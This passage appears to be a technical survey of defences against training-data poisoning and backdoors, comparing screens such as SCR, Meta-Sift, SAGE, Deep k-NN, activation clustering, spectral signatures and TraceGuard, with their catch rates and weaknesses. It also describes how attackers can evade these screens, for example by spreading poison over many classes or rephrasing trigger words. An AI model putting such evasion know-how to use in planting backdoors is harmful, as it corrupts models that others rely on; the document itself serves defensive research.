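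They set the error cutoff by running a small set of clean images through the autoencoder and fitting a normal distribution to the window errors. They flagged any image whose largest error fell in the top few percent of that distribution, and they suggest a cutoff at the 95th percentile or higher. Taken literally, this rule compares the largest error among 87,616 overlapping windows with a limit for a single window, which even a clean image could easily exceed. It would be better to collect the largest error from each clean image and base the cutoff on those.

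The test sets contained every image twice, once clean and once with a patch. AutoDetect reached an AUC of 0.965 on MS COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007, two large collections of everyday photographs, and 0.941 on a set of 1,456 pictures of military and civilian vehicles. Several anomaly detectors from industrial inspection did no better than chance on MS COCO. Liezenga and colleagues think this is because those methods are designed for images that all look alike, such as photographs of the same product on a production line.

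AutoDetect's performance depends heavily on the size of the patch. With a 25-pixel window, the AUC was 0.965 for a 25-pixel patch, 0.802 for a 20-pixel patch and 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch, which is close to guessing. The best window was always the same size as the patch, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which size to use. A patch with a picture of a banana on a white background was also harder to find than one with strong contrast throughout.

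AutoDetect takes only the image as input, so a flipped label doesn't affect its score. Liezenga and colleagues expect it to do poorly against attacks without a patch, and they did not retrain an object detector on the screened data to check whether the backdoor was gone. The attack was weak on the vehicle pictures. Even with 40% of the images poisoned, it succeeded at most 52% of the time, and ordinary performance fell so far that routine testing would probably have revealed the attack.

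The method's great advantage is that it needs little trusted data from the builder's own field. Liezenga and colleagues trained the autoencoder on MS COCO and used it unchanged on the vehicle pictures, because training it on vehicles gave no improvement. They needed verified vehicle pictures only to set the cutoff, and 99 were enough. A person can check 99 pictures carefully, though a 95th percentile based on so few depends on the five with the largest errors.

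### How much trusted data a screen needs

De-Pois needs far more trusted data. When Chen and colleagues cut the trusted set from 5% of the data to 0.5%, its accuracy and F1 score (another summary of a classifier's errors) fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, averaged over three of the attacks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under the clean-label attack was already well below that average at 5%, falling from 0.927 with a trusted set of 30% to 0.869 with 20% and 0.756 with 5% (2,500 images).

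With a trusted set of the same size, accuracy was on average 6 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. One likely reason is that 10,000 trusted images provide 1,000 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 100 per class on CIFAR-100. Results also got worse when the trusted set lacked some classes, since the generator can't produce images of a class it has never been given.

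Some newer screens use trusted samples for comparison instead of training, and need fewer of them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, used 30 verified images per class to find backdoor poison. They first train a classifier on the suspect data and use one of its late layers as a feature space. For each suspect image, with feature vector *h*, they then look for the mixture of trusted images of the same class that comes closest to it:

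$$\min_{\alpha} \; \Big\lVert h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with } \alpha_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

The *h<sub>j</sub>* are the vectors of the trusted images and the *α<sub>j</sub>* are their shares in the mixture. The residual is whatever the mixture fails to reproduce. An unusual but clean image can also leave a large residual, so Yang and colleagues look for a direction that many residuals in the same class share, since images with the same trigger should have residuals that point in a similar direction. They select the classes where this shared shift is far stronger than in the others and flag the images in those classes whose residuals extend furthest in the shared direction.

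Averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, SCR caught 99.7% of the poison with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with nine attacks each, it caught over 99.8% with false alarm rates below 0.5%. It removed nothing from clean datasets. With the *BadNets* trigger on 1% of CIFAR-10, it caught 491 of 500 poisons but also removed about 505 clean images, so about half of the images it removed were clean. SCR also depends on the attacker aiming at a single class. Without the step that singles out suspicious classes, the false alarm rate rose to between 47% and 63%, so an attacker who spreads poison over many classes could be a serious problem. Yang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

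SCR caught less poison with fewer than 30 trusted images per class, partly because of how it sets its threshold. It scores the trusted images and places the threshold above their average score by a margin that grows as the sample shrinks. The margin is about 2.5 standard deviations with 30 images but about 8 with three, and few poisons would exceed that. The total number of trusted images needed also grows with the number of classes. Thirty per class is 300 images on CIFAR-10, or 0.6% of the data, but 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, or 6% of the data.

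### When the trusted set contains poison

All of this assumes that the trusted samples are clean. Han and colleagues cite tests from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) in which a little poison in the trusted set weakened five well-known defences. Only one of the five, the frequency detector, screens training data. The others inspect or repair finished models, or train a model in a way that tolerates wrong labels.

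| Defence | Poison in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poisoned trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (flags poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | Catch rate | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD (detects backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 81.8% |
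| MW-Net (tolerates wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | Learner's accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a collapse with less than 1% poison, but that is strictly true only of I-BAU. MW-Net lost a moderate amount of accuracy when a fifth of its trusted set was mislabelled.

De-Pois was less fragile than the frequency detector. Chen and colleagues found that its accuracy fell by about 10% on average when the trusted set contained poison, changed little as the amount increased, and dropped quickly only once the poison passed 20%. Screens differ in how well they tolerate poison in the trusted set, so a builder needs to test their own by deliberately adding some.

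The obvious remedy is to have people check the trusted set. Zeng and colleagues tried this in the trial where 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons with correct labels. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether it was clean and matched the label.

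They did much better when the label was wrong. They caught 92% of the examples with flipped labels and 89% of those where the attacker had changed both the image and the label. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

Suppose annotators check 1,000 images, 100 of which are altered but correctly labeled. At these rates, they would approve about 86 of the altered images and 818 of the 900 clean ones, so the approved set would be 9.5% poison, hardly better than the original 10%. If the altered images had flipped labels, the approved set would be about 1% poison. That is a big improvement, but 1% was also enough to ruin the frequency detector. Zeng and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and people might notice more in larger pictures.

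### Extracting a clean subset from poisoned data

Software can also look for a clean subset, usually by scoring how unusual each sample is and keeping the most typical ones. Zeng and colleagues tried five such methods on CIFAR-10, and none reliably produced a clean set. The worst result came from a method that uses a model trained on the poisoned data to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then keeps the images closest to that reconstruction. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, every image this method chose from the attacked class was poisoned, although 90% of the images in that class were clean. Presumably the model had learned the trigger as a typical feature of the class.

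Their own method, Meta-Sift, rests on a different observation. A model trained only on clean samples should make large errors on poisoned ones, since their images or labels don't follow the same pattern. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the dataset that makes these errors as large as possible:

$$\max_{B} \sum_{i \notin B} L\big(\theta^*(B), z_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{j \in B} L(\theta, z_j)$$

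*B* is the part of the data used for training, *θ\*(B)* is the model trained on it, and *L* is that model's loss on a sample *z*. *B* must contain at least half the data and the same number of samples from each class. If poison is in the minority, the best split should leave it outside *B*.

Trying every possible split is out of the question, so Zeng and colleagues approximate the search:

1. They give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead of placing it firmly inside or outside *B*. A tiny network with 100 nodes computes the weight from the sample's loss.
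2. They train a classifier for one pass over the data with all weights at 1.
3. In a second pass, they make a trial update of the classifier on each batch, work out how different weights would have changed the loss on the samples with low weight, adjust the tiny network accordingly and then update the classifier for real.
4. They repeat the process several times from different random starting points. Each run scores a copy of the data with the images randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred.
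5. They average the weights and keep the samples with the highest ones in each class.

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to pick 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under 12 different attacks, and it never picked a poisoned one. It also picked none on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The whole process took about 500 seconds, while methods that first need a fully trained model took more than 5,400. With a set chosen by Meta-Sift, I-BAU cut the success rate of the *BadNets* attack on traffic signs to 10.7%. The rate was 12.6% with a set known to be clean and 96.6% with a random sample of the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues also tried to disguise poison so that it would earn high weights, but none of it reached the top 1,000.

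Meta-Sift requires the poison to be a minority in each class, a condition that an attacker who supplies most of the examples of a rare class could violate. It takes a lot of memory because it keeps several models and several altered copies of the data. It can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset as clean. On the traffic signs, it could safely choose around 4,000 of the 39,209 images against flipped labels, but only about 2,000 against Narcissus. Five percent is ample for AutoDetect's cutoff and roughly what SCR needs, but De-Pois scored 0.756 on CIFAR-10 with that much trusted data. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the chosen images are more uniform than the rest, in which case a screen trained on them could reject clean but unusual images.

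Meta-Sift does not work as a screen either. Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-weighted images from CIFAR-10 sets that each contained 500 clean-label poisons, and this caught between 24 and 105 of the poisons. Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift's ranking to keep poison out of the top, which does not push it to the bottom.

### Collecting the trusted set

The safest samples are those that attackers could not have tampered with, such as pictures a company took itself or records from before it accepted outside data. Their origin is better evidence that they are clean than inspection of the images would be. Paying annotators to inspect the data is still worthwhile if the main worry is flipped labels, since they catch about nine in ten. If all the data come from outside, a builder can use Meta-Sift to select a small subset and have people check its labels.

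Coverage of the classes matters as much as the size of the trusted set. In tests of SAGE, Han and colleagues compared a verified set with the same number of clean images from every class against one drawn at random. SAGE discarded about 180 to 220 clean images with the balanced set and about 1,500 to 2,200 with the random one.

A careful check may also turn up some poison, which the builder should keep. SAGE's 22 verified images were two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. With this balanced clean set, those two poisons were enough for SAGE to find most of the 500 poisoned images in three of the attacks. It needed about five confirmed poisons when the clean images were drawn at random.

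## Comparing samples in a trained network's feature space

SCR belongs to a family of screens that run every sample through a network, keep the vector from a late layer, and assess the sample by its nearest neighbours or the group it falls into. Several of these screens need no trusted data.

Raw images are a poor basis for such comparisons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned 10% of the MNIST digits. Grouping the images by their pixels separated clean from poisoned with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 99.97% when they were grouped by a network's vectors. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) explain the difference in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. A trigger predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly, so a network trained on the poisoned data learns to respond to it strongly, which moves the vectors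 of triggered images away from those of the rest of their class. A network trained on other data has not learned to respond to the trigger, although the poison cannot corrupt it either.

### Voting among neighbours

For each training sample, Deep k-NN finds the *k* samples whose feature vectors are closest by Euclidean distance. If the sample's label is not the most common one among those neighbors, Deep k-NN drops it.

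*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses a *k*-nearest-neighbour vote against poisons like the fish that Shafahi and colleagues moved towards a dog. Such a poison is labelled "fish" but sits among dogs, which outvote it. The vote fails if *k* is too small, because an attacker who plants many poisons around the same dog gives each of them neighbours that are also labelled "fish". If *k* is more than twice the number of poisons, they can't be a majority in any neighbourhood. A defender doesn't know that number, but values of *k* between one and two times the size of a class worked well in the tests. Much larger values removed too many clean images.

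On CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 poisons made with the method of Shafahi and colleagues, along with 0.6% of the clean images. It also removed all 510 poisons from an attack that surrounds the target with five poisons instead of placing them on top of it, along with 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded afterwards. In both tests, the network that supplied the vectors had trained only on clean images.

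Rare classes may have too few members to outvote the poisons among them. The defence became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Copying the images of small classes until all classes were the same size fixed this.

The catch rate was lower in a larger test. Han and colleagues planted 500 poisons at a time in CIFAR-10, using three attacks at three strengths each, and Deep k-NN caught between 19 and 219 of them on average. Against the method of Shafahi and colleagues, it caught 34 poisons when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, 85 at a limit of 16, and 115 at a limit of 22. This fits the assumption behind the vote that a poison has moved out of its own class and into another. A poison that has changed only slightly probably stays near its own class, where its label agrees with its neighbours'.

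Gradient matching, another of the three attacks, alters poisons so that training on them pushes the learner's weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. It doesn't aim to move the poisons towards the target, and Deep k-NN caught only 19 to 56 of them.

At the weakest setting of gradient matching, Deep k-NN removed only 19 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10%. The learner's accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, which is far more than removing 205 of 50,000 images should cause. The defended learners therefore probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way, which may explain part of the drop in attack success. For Deep k-NN and the other screens in the same test, the number of poisons caught is safer evidence of how well the screen works.

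### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering looks for a group of poisons inside a class:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. Run every training sample through it and keep the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the samples by label and compress each vector to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
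5. Decide whether one of the two groups is poison.

Comparing samples in feature space relies on the network using different features to reach the same label. The network labels a real speed limit sign by that sign's features, and it gives the same label to a stop sign with a yellow square because of the features of a stop sign plus the square. The two signs therefore produce different activations.

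Step 5 is necessary because k-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison. Judging by how clean classes split in the tests, discarding the smaller group of every class would waste between 30% and 50% of the clean data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest three checks. The first is size, since a class with 15% poison splits 15 to 85, while clean classes split more evenly. The second is the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two groups are, though one poisoned class scored as low as a clean one. The third was the most reliable but takes the most computation. It trains a new model without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group, so that stop signs mislabelled as speed limits are classified as stop signs.

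The method was almost perfectly accurate on MNIST, photographs of traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, the attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method split the reviews labelled negative into groups of 4,798 and 479. The typical words of the smaller group included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which made the poisoning easy for a person to spot. Natural variety within a class did little harm to accuracy. When the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it, accuracy stayed above 99.8%, probably because the network had not been trained to tell the three apart.

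In all of these tests, the poison came from another class, had the wrong label and made up about a tenth or more of the class it was labeled as. Fainter triggers are harder to detect. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned vectors do not separate well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel. Clean-label backdoors are a more basic problem because the poisoned images belong to the class they are labeled as. A new model would give them the label they already have, so the most reliable check would not flag them.

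### Scoring samples along one direction

Tran and his co-authors also train a network on the suspect data and examine one label at a time, but they give each sample a score. They subtract the class average $\bar R$ from every vector $R(x_i)$ and find the direction *v* along which the results vary most. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$s_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

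If a class contains many clean samples and a few poisoned ones, and the two groups are far enough apart, *v* points roughly from one group to the other. The poisoned samples then get the highest scores, because the class average lies close to the clean samples. The defender removes the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and retrains the network.

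Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark that was sometimes a single pixel, to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In most runs, fewer than ten of the poisoned images remained after the removal. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, in a run where the backdoor had worked only 74% of the time before the removal. After retraining, images with the mark fooled the model about as often as they fooled one trained on clean data.

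The defender must guess the number of poisons, and the method removes images from every class. A defender who expects 500 poisons would remove 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total, so precision could not exceed 7%. Removing them hardly changed the learner's accuracy, but the loss might matter to a builder with little data.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the score is bound to work. Suppose a share *ε* of the class is poison, the clean and poisoned populations have average vectors $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and neither population has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Removing the highest scores is then enough if

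$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition requires the averages to be 7.7 standard deviations apart at 10% poison and 24.5 apart at 1%. Although it is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant of 6 is loose, it shows why rare poisons are harder to find this way.

An attacker can also remove the separation between poisoned and clean samples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the score on poisons that lie among the clean images of the target class in feature space. The defence was told which class to search and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisons. It found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in the best case.

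Spectral signatures are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to the training data of models that work with program code. Poisoning 1% of that data was enough for every attack to succeed completely.

### A design fitted to one attack

Beta Poisoning lowers the accuracy of simple classifiers by adding blends of real images from one class, labeled as another. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) noticed in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* that these blends lie very close together and near the average of the class they imitate. They used these two traits to build four detectors that compare images without a trained network.

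One detector flags any sample whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small. Another flags any sample that lies close to the average of the opposite class. Neither made any mistakes in tests on the digits 4 and 6, or on aeroplanes and ships, with 20% of the samples poisoned. A third, based on clustering, was nearly as good. The fourth compares the labels of near and more distant neighbours, and only 55% to 62% of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

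Gulciftci and Gursoy got these perfect scores by choosing the settings that gave each detector its best accuracy, which a defender without labelled poison cannot do. They left tests on other attacks to future work, and the detectors could fail on some of them. Randomly flipping labels doesn't pack samples together, so the detector based on neighbour distance would miss the mislabelled samples, and it would probably flag harmless near-duplicates instead. The detector based on the class average requires the defender to know which class the attacker is imitating.

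### SAGE

The screens described so far rely on assumptions about where poisons lie. SAGE instead learns where they lie from confirmed poisons, and removes any image that resembles those poisons more than it resembles the verified clean images.

A classifier trained on 22 verified images would memorise them, so Han and colleagues train only the network that computes the vectors, using images from CIFAR-100 instead. Each training step takes 800 images, divided into four groups with two images per class in each. The groups take turns as the reference. SAGE predicts the class of every image outside the reference group by averaging the labels of the reference images, giving more weight to similar ones, and then adjusts the network to improve the predictions. These predictions depend only on similarity, whereas ordinary classifier training can separate the classes without placing similar images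 close together.

SAGE then freezes the network and uses the verified images as the reference. Each has a value *g* of 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score of a new image *i* is the weighted average of these values:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp\big(\tau \,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)\big)\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp\big(\tau \,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)\big)}$$

*z* stands for an image's vector, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The scale *τ* comes from training and determines how much the closest references dominate the vote. SAGE removes the image if the score is 0.5 or more.

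Suppose the 22 verified images are the reference, *τ* is 13, and the sample being screened is a poisoned picture of a ship. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Verified images | Number | Similarity | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed poisons | 2 | 0.8 | 32,860 | 65,719 |
| Clean ships | 2 | 0.6 | 2,441 | 4,881 |
| Clean images of other classes | 18 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 66 |

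The score is 65,719 / 70,666, or 0.93, so SAGE removes the picture. A clean ship with a similarity of 0.6 to the poisons and 0.7 to the clean ships would score 0.21, and SAGE would keep it.

The result depends heavily on *τ*. Han and colleagues report a learned value of about 13 in one table and about 3.5 in another for what appear to be the same settings. At 3.5, the 20 clean images together outweigh the two poisons, so the poisoned ship scores 0.44 and SAGE lets it through. Anyone rebuilding the screen should check which value their own training produces.

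Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven clean-label attacks. Three use no trigger and aim to make the learner misclassify a single image: the method of Shafahi and colleagues, gradient matching, and Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons so that the target lies near their centre. The table gives averages over 20 runs at the middle strength, with 500 poisons in each run. "Success" means the attack success rate.

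| Attack | Success, no screen | SAGE: caught / removed | SAGE: success | Deep k-NN: caught / removed | Deep k-NN: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues' method | 25% | 497 / 769 | 0% | 85 / 273 | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 496 / 832 | 0% | 176 / 363 | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 480 / 897 | 5% | 39 / 225 | 10% |

At all three strengths, SAGE caught at least 480 of the 500 poisons, removed no more than 2% of the data, and kept attack success at 5% or less. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, catching 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but removing them still cut the attack's success from 30% to 10%. Training the network takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and screening 50,000 images takes four minutes.

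The other four attacks are clean-label backdoors. Narcissus computes a trigger that pushes images strongly towards the target class. The three Wicked attacks use existing triggers and choose the images that will have the most effect. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by rescaling each class's vectors to make poisons stand out more. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | No screen | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
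|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% |

Activation clustering had no effect on the Wicked attacks, as expected when poisoned samples belong to the class they are labeled as. SAGE reduced all four attacks, but not enough to make them useless to an attacker, possibly because its network never trained on the triggers and so responds to them only weakly. FLARE, another screen, held the Wicked attacks to 10% or less, but it removed so much data that the learner's accuracy fell to about 50%.

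SAGE also needs someone to find the confirmed poisons and to verify the clean images without mistakes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert would have to examine about 200 random images to find two poisons, and at 0.01% about 20,000. The confirmed poisons have to resemble the rest, so SAGE would probably miss a second attacker's poisons if nobody had found any of them. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would weaken their effect, but they did not test this.

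### TraceGuard: images with text

When each sample pairs an image with text, the image's vector can also be compared with the text's vector. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compute both with CLIP, a public pair of networks that places matching images and captions close together. TraceGuard needs no trusted samples and does not train the learner before screening.

Its design starts from what an attack must do to succeed. A few poisons have to outweigh a much larger number of clean samples, so they must all push the learner in the same direction. A simplified analysis of training suggests that the combined push depends on how many poisons share a pattern and how well their effects line up. An attacker can make every pair look natural on its own, but removing the shared pattern would weaken the attack. TraceGuard therefore looks for such patterns across the whole dataset, using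 six features:

- Image-to-text support takes the ten most similar images and averages the similarity between their texts and the sample's own text. A low value is suspicious.
- Text-to-image support does the same in the other direction.
- Neighbour disagreement compares the samples reached by moving to image neighbours and then text neighbours with those reached in the opposite order.
- The support gap measures how much closer a sample is to its neighbours in one medium than in the other.
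- Text-span frequency is the share of the dataset that contains the sample's most common phrase.
- Erasure gain measures how much better the text fits those of similar images after the deletion of one phrase.

No single feature is enough to catch both kinds of poison. At a false alarm rate of 5%, phrase frequency caught every poison from an attack that uses a trigger word, but only 2% of those from Shadowcast, which teaches a model to mistake one concept for another. Neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons and 9% of the trigger-word poisons.

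TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each sample in their top 10%. It picks the ranking whose top samples agree best with the others, then decides how much of it to treat as suspicious. For each of 11 fixed shares *p*, from 1% to 70%, it computes the contrast *c*, which is the average count inside the top *p* minus the average count outside. It chooses the *p* that maximises

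$$p\,(c - 2) \qquad \text{with } c \ge 1$$

Suppose the top 5% have an average count of 4 and the rest average 0.3. The contrast is 3.7 and the value is 0.05 × (3.7 − 2) = 0.085. If the top 10% average 3 and the rest 0.2, the contrast is 2.8 and the value is 0.10 × (2.8 − 2) = 0.080, so TraceGuard selects 5%.

It then looks for a better set of samples to remove. If many of the suspicious samples share a phrase that is rare in the whole dataset, it considers every sample with that phrase, including lower-ranked ones. It also looks for a sharp drop in a feature's values just below a small top group. Among the sets that qualify, it removes the one with the highest contrast. On MP-Nav, an attack related to Shadowcast, this refinement raised the catch rate from 5% to 100% and cut the false alarm rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

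On average across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard caught 98.4% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean ones. The best competing filter, which uses a vision-language model to check whether image and text agree, caught 46.9% and wrongly flagged 23.0%. After training on the data filtered by TraceGuard, attack success or the equivalent measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups, although one of those attacks had barely worked even without filtering. Ordinary performance sometimes fell sharply, by 18.8 points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav.

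A high catch rate did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisons from ToxicTextCLIP, which alters only the text, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all of the poisons would have lowered it to 1.55%, so the missed 9% were enough to keep the attack working.

TraceGuard also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% of a clean dataset that mixed several sources. Informed attackers could also weaken it. In the attack with the trigger word, using two alternative phrasings cut the catch rate from 100% to 12.7%, and attack success rose from 1.55% to 16.5%. Another attack, BadCLIP++, could evade the screen only by becoming much weaker.

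The most serious weakness of these methods may be that they miss rare poison. When Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. The expired domains behind LAION-400M would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of the dataset.

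## Letting several models vote on each sample

TraceGuard combines several features because no single feature catches every kind of poison. The same idea can extend to whole models, which vote on each sample. The benefit depends on the voting rule and on whether the models make mistakes on the same samples.

### What a vote can gain

Suppose three models each catch 80% of the poisoned samples and flag 5% of the clean ones. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one model makes a mistake by another no more likely. The builder can discard a sample if any model flags it, if a majority do, or only if all three do. Under the majority rule, the chance of catching a poisoned sample is the chance that exactly two models flag it plus the chance that all three do:

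$$3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.8^3 = 0.896$$

The same calculation with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The table applies each rule to the earlier case of 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Poisons caught | Clean images discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 80% | 5% | 400 | 2,475 | 14% |
| Any model flags | 99.2% | 14.3% | 496 | 7,060 | 7% |
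| Majority flags | 89.6% | 0.7% | 448 | 359 | 56% |
| All models flag | 51.2% | 0.01% | 256 | 6 | 98% |

The majority rule beats a single model on both error rates. Each of the other two rules improves one rate but worsens the other.

These gains disappear if the models all miss the same poisons. If all three miss the same 20%, every rule catches 80%, as one model would. Partial overlap also lowers the catch rate. If 10% of poisons are invisible to all three models, and each model independently misses another 10% of the total, the majority rule catches 86.9%. The "any" rule catches 89.9%, instead of the 99.2% it would catch if all misses were independent. Adding more models of the same kind moves the catch rate towards 90% but never past it.

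### Committees that check labels

Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, used a committee to find samples with wrong labels. Its members were a decision tree, a linear classifier, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each sample the label of the most similar training sample. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training data at random into four parts.
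2. Train all three classifiers on three of the parts and let them predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat until each part has had its turn, so that no classifier judges a sample it trained on.
3. Count a vote against a sample whenever a classifier's prediction differs from the sample's label.
4. Discard the samples with at least two votes against them (a majority filter) or with three (a consensus filter), and train the learner on the rest.

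They added random labelling errors between easily confused classes, such as bare ground and shrubs, to five datasets. One contained satellite readings of the vegetation at 3,398 places. With 14% of its training labels wrong, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 76.5%. The majority filter raised it to 85.0%, the consensus filter to 82.8%, and filtering with the nearest-neighbour classifier alone to 82.4%.

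The table shows how well each filter found the errors planted in the same data, at the lowest and highest error rates tested.

| Filter | Catch rate, 3.5% of labels wrong | False alarm rate | Catch rate, 29% of labels wrong | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour alone | 93% | 18% | 58% | 31% |
| Majority | 95% | 16% | 63% | 29% |
| Consensus | 86% | 6% | 34% | 10% |

Voting helped much less than expected for independent models. If the other two classifiers were about as accurate as the nearest-neighbour one, and their errors were independent, the false alarm rate at the lower error rate would have been about 9% for the majority filter and 0.6% for the consensus filter. The measured rates were 16% and 6%, so the three classifiers must often have misclassified the same samples. Some of those shared false alarms may have been real mistakes in the original labels, since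 Brodley and Friedl counted only the errors they had planted.

Unusual samples are a likely reason for shared errors, because all three classifiers tend to get them wrong. This problem was severe in a dataset of Australian bushfire records, which rated each day from 1 (no fire) to 8. Before the researchers had planted any errors, the majority filter discarded about 95% of the days with a fire, leaving 49 of 972. A decision tree trained on the remaining data was still more accurate than one trained on everything, because about 70% of days had no fire and the tree had learned to predict that almost every time. The filter would therefore have seemed to work to anyone checking only overall accuracy.

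Brodley and Friedl recommend the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when they are plentiful, because keeping wrong labels generally did more harm in their tests than losing good samples. But their tests used random label errors, not ones chosen by an attacker. A committee of this kind cannot catch clean-label poison, because those samples are correctly labeled. It would probably also miss many backdoors with false labels, because the random split puts triggered samples into all four parts. Every classifier then trains on some of them and can learn to predict the attacker's label for the rest.

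### Models trained on separate stretches of time

Splitting the data by time avoids that problem if the poison arrives in bursts. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, worked with detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, a detector learns to treat it as normal and misses it from then on.

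They recorded 500 hours of traffic from three servers, about four million packets. They cut the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each, 100 in all. An attack that lasted a few hours could therefore corrupt only a few models. All 100 models then voted on every packet *P* in the next 100 hours:

$$\text{score}(P) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_i(P)$$

*L<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if model *i* classifies the packet as abnormal and 0 otherwise. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is either the same for every model or equal to the number of packets that model trained on, and *W* is the sum of the weights. Packets that scored above a threshold *V* were set aside, and the final detector trained on the rest. The vote only selects training data for the final detector, unlike in some other ensembles, where the members' votes are the prediction.

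The threshold *V* determines how many models an attacker has to corrupt. With equal weights and *V* at 0.35, the screen removes a packet if more than 35 of the 100 models classify it as abnormal. If an attacker corrupted ten models, the other 90 could still vote to remove the packet. The attacker would have to poison 65 slices to be sure of getting it through. Thresholds between 0.15 and 0.45 worked best.

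The last 100 hours served as the test. Without screening, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attacks on any server, because it had trained on them. With screening, it caught all of them, with a false alarm rate of at most 0.34%. Screening also raised the detection rate of a second detector, Payl, from 0–64% to 61–87% across the servers, but Payl's false alarm rate rose on two of them, in one case from 0.8% to 6.6%. These figures measure the final detectors. The screen's own catch rate is unknown because Cretu and colleagues did not know the true label of every training packet.

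The method depends on attacks being brief. When the researchers put the same attack packet into every slice, and into the traffic they were screening, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. Similarly, an attacker could target a learner that retrains every few months by adding a little poison to every batch.

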